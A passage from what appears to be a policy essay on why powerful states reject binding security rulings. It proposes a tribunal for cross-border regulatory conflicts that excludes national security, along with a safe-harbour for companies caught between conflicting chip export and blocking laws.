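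The United States and China have both rejected binding judgments on security. The United States refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and China refused to accept the 2016 arbitration award on its claims in the South China Sea. One reason may be that a government has far more to lose in a security case than in an ordinary one. As a rough illustration, suppose a government expects to win 60 per cent of its cases and gains 1 point from each win. If it loses 10 points with each defeat in a security case, its average result is a loss of 3.4 points per case (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10), so it stays away. If it loses only 1 point with each defeat in an ordinary case, its average result is a gain of 0.2 points.

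Leaving out national security would therefore make a tribunal acceptable to more governments, but it would also put the American chip rule and probably much of China's blocking law outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal would still be worth having because it could decide whether a French company may send test records to Singapore, or which of two regulators' deadlines applies to the same incident. The European Union, Singapore and China already accept binding appeals in trade disputes, so they could start the tribunal without the United States.

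When powerful states won't submit a dispute to a tribunal, governments could at least agree not to punish a company for failing to do what another state has made illegal. The company would have to report the conflict promptly, apply for any available exemption and stop the disputed work while it waits. The Singaporean operator would still lose its customer, but it would keep its supply of chips and its assets in Shanghai.
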